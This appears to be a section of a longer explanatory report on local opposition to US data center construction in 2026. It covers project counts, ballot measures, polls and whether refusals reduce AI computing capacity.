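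## How much local opposition has slowed data center construction

By one count, local opposition blocked or delayed about 120 American data center projects in the first half of 2026. Construction still reached a record in the same months, partly because opponents mostly stop projects before construction begins, and some of those projects are later revived or moved. Nobody has shown that refusals have reduced the computing power available for AI, but the largest wave of cancellations is too recent to have affected it.

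### The national counts

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The second-quarter total was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For all of 2025, Fortune (2026) gives 48 projects worth $156 billion.

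Two other organisations, Relae and Heatmap, count only cancellations, and their figures for the third quarter differ widely. Relae, a climate company, found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the halted investment at $64 billion, apparently from the same data. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives about $130 billion for the same three months.

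| Period | Who counted | What the count covers | Projects | Value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch, via Fortune | Blocked or delayed | 48 | 156 |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | 130 |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, via TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | 68 |
| July–September 2026 | Relae, via Johnson | Stopped | 16 | 64 |
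| July–September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | 130 |

Heatmap, a news site that also sells market data, contacts public officials and reads regulatory filings as well as local news. That may be why it finds more cancellations than Relae.

News reports often do not clearly distinguish delays from cancellations. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* describes all the projects in the first-quarter count as "successfully blocked". Fortune reported a little over 20 cancellations that quarter, so perhaps fewer than a third of the 75 had been cancelled. Counts of cancellations also vary by source. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) had found only four by February, with another four projects unlikely to go ahead.

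*Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch's count of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March. Three months later it was 843. Opposition probably didn't double in one quarter and then almost stop growing, so the researchers may have counted many older groups for the first time that winter.

The number of blocked projects may also have risen partly because developers proposed more of them. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, told S&P Global that opposition was likely to grow as long as the building boom did.

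### What the totals include

Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025, counts a project as "blocked" if officials deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. A project is "delayed" if something has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. If the developer instead proposes something similar nearby, that counts as a separate project and the first one stays blocked.

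Of the $64 billion in the title of Data Center Watch's report, $46 billion was for delayed projects and $18 billion for blocked ones. A single campus in Arizona made up $14 billion of the blocked total, and its developer, Tract, announced a similar one in the same part of the state three months after withdrawing it. Another $500 million was for a data center in Virginia that the developer had already brought back in a smaller form. That leaves about $3.3 billion, or 5% of the $64 billion, in blocked projects with no successor mentioned. The share may be higher in the 2026 totals, but checking it would require buying the project-level data. Data Center Watch sells that data to people who want to assess political risk, so it has some interest in the risk looking large.

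It is also hard to tell whether opposition caused a delay. The researchers rely on local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements, and they warn that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". Rogelberg describes a developer that withdrew a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but blamed changes to the zoning rules. Residents may have brought about those changes, or the developer may have had other reasons to leave. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in New Brunswick, where the city cited doubts about the power supply as well as public input.

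The dollar values are the weakest part of the totals. An announced value is what a developer hopes to spend over many years, with no commitment to spend it. Data Center Watch listed projects worth $68 billion as blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers years of planned spending, so it is misleading to compare it with actual capital investment nationwide that quarter, which Industrial Info, a market research firm, puts at $49.3 billion. Industrial Info also lists 2,441 American data centers due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, worth $2.48 trillion. The projects disrupted in the first half of 2026 come to about 8% of that value, and developers would never have built some of them anyway.

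The totals can also be too low. Heatmap found that only about 60% of projects disclose a value. The totals also miss towns that act before anyone proposes a data center, because there is no project to cancel. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples, including an Arkansas county that halted data centers until 2031 without a specific proposal. New Brunswick would add at most one project to a national count and nothing to its dollar value, because nobody published a cost.

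### What happens after a refusal

Local opposition has ended some projects entirely. The closest match to New Brunswick is Peculiar, Missouri, where a group called "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar" opposed a $1.5 billion data center. In October 2024 the city blocked the project by removing data centers from its zoning ordinance. Peculiar had a named developer with a proposal, but New Brunswick had neither.

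The city council in San Marcos, Texas, rejected a data center the day before New Brunswick's vote. Hundreds of residents came to City Hall, and the debate lasted nearly nine hours, according to *Big Tech wants more data centers*. That article appeared the same week, too early to show whether the developer gave up or looked for another site.

Tract withdrew its plan for a data center campus in May 2024 after residents around Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, pressed officials not to rezone the land. It then won the support of Buckeye's mayor before announcing a similar campus elsewhere in the region, near the local airport.

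DC Blox proposed a data center of up to 195,000 square feet and 50 MW in Henrico County, Virginia, but withdrew the plan after complaints about noise and appearance. In February 2025 it announced a single-storey building of 65,000 square feet on the same property, farther from homes. The new building would be a third of the size, but it would stand on land that did not need rezoning, so there would be no rezoning vote, which had been the neighbours' best chance to stop the project. The company still needed site plan approval.

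Construction can also go ahead despite a local refusal. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center and construction began weeks later. The developers have since obtained $16 billion in construction financing for a campus that Oracle is leasing in Saline Township, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*.

Other disputes go to court, as in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a huge data center project led residents to campaign for an ordinance requiring voter approval of future developments. Voters passed it, and a regional chamber of commerce sued to block it. Miston (2026) reports in *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance* that the judge sided with the city and the citizens' group in October. The ordinance does not stop the project that prompted it.

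Developers have had mixed results in court. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that some were already winning. But Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming. The judge left the developer free to sue again. The New Jersey lawsuits are part of the same trend. Activist groups have also sued, filing at least three lawsuits against a $24.7 billion project in Prince William County, Virginia, after the county approved it.

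Heatmap's data suggest that about half of the projects that met local resistance in 2026 were cancelled. The share of computing capacity lost is probably smaller, since developers can move a cancelled project to another town.

### Whether AI has less computing power as a result

The property firm CBRE counted 7,481 MW of data centers under construction in eight main markets in the first half of 2026, Data Center Frontier reported. That was a record, and about 25% more than a year earlier. Completed capacity in those markets had grown by a third, to 10,903 MW, and only 1.4% of it was vacant. Tenants had already leased 80% of the space under construction.

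These figures rule out a collapse in building, but construction might have grown faster without the opposition. Most of the data centers under construction in early 2026 were probably approved before the opposition reached its present size. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Most projects cancelled in the third quarter of 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so any shortage caused by the cancellations has yet to appear.

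CBRE calls local resistance "a serious obstacle" and ranks community engagement alongside obtaining power as a constraint on development. Construction in Northern Virginia, the largest market, grew more slowly than in Atlanta, partly because of limits on land, permits and power. In the New York–New Jersey market, rents for customers needing more than 10 MW rose 19% in six months. Higher rents show that capacity is scarce, but not how much of the scarcity comes from rejected projects.

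Shortages of power and equipment also delay data centers, which makes the effect of local refusals harder to isolate. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the 140 data centers due in 2026 to run into trouble. The firm blamed a lack of power and grid equipment as well as opposition. If transformers are the main limit, a town that refuses a data center may only free a transformer for a project elsewhere, leaving the national total unchanged. Showing that opposition reduced total computing power would require a list of projects that had power and equipment ready, lost their sites to opposition, and found no substitute. Nobody seems to have published one.

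Known cancellations are still small compared with expected growth. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites Heatmap's estimate that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035, and the share for 2026 will be larger.

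The New Brunswick data center was too small to have much effect on total construction. At an estimated 3 MW, it would have been 0.04% of the capacity under construction in CBRE's eight markets. Even at 14 MW, it would have been about 0.19%.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans now oppose having a data center nearby, but pollsters have asked different questions. News reports on the four polls below give no sample sizes.

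| Poll | Who answered | Date | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Americans | Reported in April 2026 | Opposed to a data center in their community | 65% |
| Fairleigh Dickinson | New Jersey voters | 14 April 2026 | For a construction ban until there are more power plants | Nearly two-thirds |
| Stockton | New Jersey registered voters | 5 May 2026 | For a ban in their own town | 56% |
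| Heatmap Pro | Americans | June 2026 | Opposed to data centers near their homes | About 70% |

AFP's report in the Manchester Times does not give Quinnipiac's exact wording, so it is unclear whether the question mentioned AI. Some people who object to an "AI data center" might accept one that stored bank records. According to Tom's Hardware, only about half of Americans told Ipsos in late 2025 that they did not want a data center nearby. Opposition has probably grown since then, but the change in wording makes the size of the increase uncertain.

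The Stockton poll comes closest to separating objections to data centers themselves from objections to AI, because it covered both. NJ Spotlight News reported that four in five voters were at least somewhat concerned about data centers' effect on electricity costs, and only 8% thought data centers benefited their communities. 41% said AI would make their lives worse, while 56% wanted a ban on data centers in their town. At least 15% of voters therefore wanted a ban without expecting AI to make their lives worse, so dislike of AI can't explain all of the support for bans.

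Concern about AI could still explain much of the support for a ban. Nearly three-quarters of the voters thought AI would take more jobs than it created, a larger share than wanted a ban. The wording of the Fairleigh Dickinson question suggests that electricity mattered more, because the ban it described would end once there were more power plants. But someone who wanted to stop AI would also have had reason to say yes. A better test would describe the same building to two groups, calling it an AI data center for one and an ordinary data center for the other.

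### The November 2026 votes

On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They passed 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review developments including data centers.

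Some measures were about particular projects. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires voter approval for a data center costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the approved uses for an area of land. New Brunswick's council removed the same kind of permission. A non-binding measure supporting data centers failed in New Jersey.

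*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. Nine of the measures were non-binding, and others only set conditions, such as financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks. The article therefore overstates the results when it says that, outside Harwood, voters either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

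The results are also not nationally representative. By Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and four of those concerned different pieces of land in one city. Measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry enough to collect signatures. Still, a margin this large in ten states is strong evidence that opposition extends beyond the people who attend council meetings.

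Whether data centers decide elections for office is less clear. In September, Data Center Watch found "limited evidence" that they consistently do. One local exception is Warrenton, Virginia, where voters in 2024 removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data center and was up for election. Voters have many other issues to consider in a race for governor or Congress.

### The case for building and the case for refusing

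Tax revenue is the main benefit for a host town. Andover's mayor expected $5 million a year, a large sum for a township of about 6,000 people. Construction also creates many jobs, but few are permanent. Alyssa Maurice, who runs Stockton's polling, told NJ Spotlight News that many residents seem to think the downsides outweigh the revenue and the "relatively modest permanent job creation".

Opponents also argue that residents pay some of the costs. Lorraine McAvoy, who lives near the Wake County site, said utility customers, not the developer, would pay for infrastructure improvements. In March, seven large AI companies pledged to offset their electricity use by investing in new generation. Critics told AFP voluntary promises were not enough. Binding rules on who pays would address much of this objection, but not complaints about noise or land.

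The low vacancy rate shows that there is real demand for computing. People use data centers for medical research and disaster planning as well as for chatbots, and a country that blocked them everywhere would lose some of those benefits. But demand doesn't prove that a particular data center does more good than harm, because the tenant's rent doesn't compensate neighbours who lose sleep or distant households whose bills go up.

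Supporters also argue that the United States must build quickly to stay ahead of China in AI. This is a serious argument against a long national moratorium, which could reduce the country's total computing power. It is a weak argument against one town's refusal if the developer builds elsewhere, and it barely applies to the refusal of a 3 MW building. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, has claimed that national groups opposing data centers receive Chinese money. Experts told Rogelberg that there was little evidence for this and that the opposition was organic. Who funds the opposition also has no bearing on whether residents' complaints about noise or bills are true.

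A more troubling objection is that refusals push the burdens of data centers onto other towns. Tract's move in Arizona is one example, and CBRE reports that developers are heading to rural Georgia, partly because approvals there are less risky. Some local governments seem to expect this. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a moratorium after developers approached neighbouring communities, although nobody had proposed a data center in Harpersville. If the best-organised towns refuse first, data centers may end up where people have the least time and money to fight them. Mahoney writes that data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color.

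Many opponents would reply that they want a national moratorium precisely because developers can move to another American town. Their position is consistent, but a moratorium would lead to a loss of computing power that a single town's refusal avoids. Others prefer to let each town decide, and a town that knowingly accepts a data center in return for tax revenue isn't obviously a victim of its neighbour's refusal. That defence works only where residents hear about the project in time to object, and many in Vineland did not.
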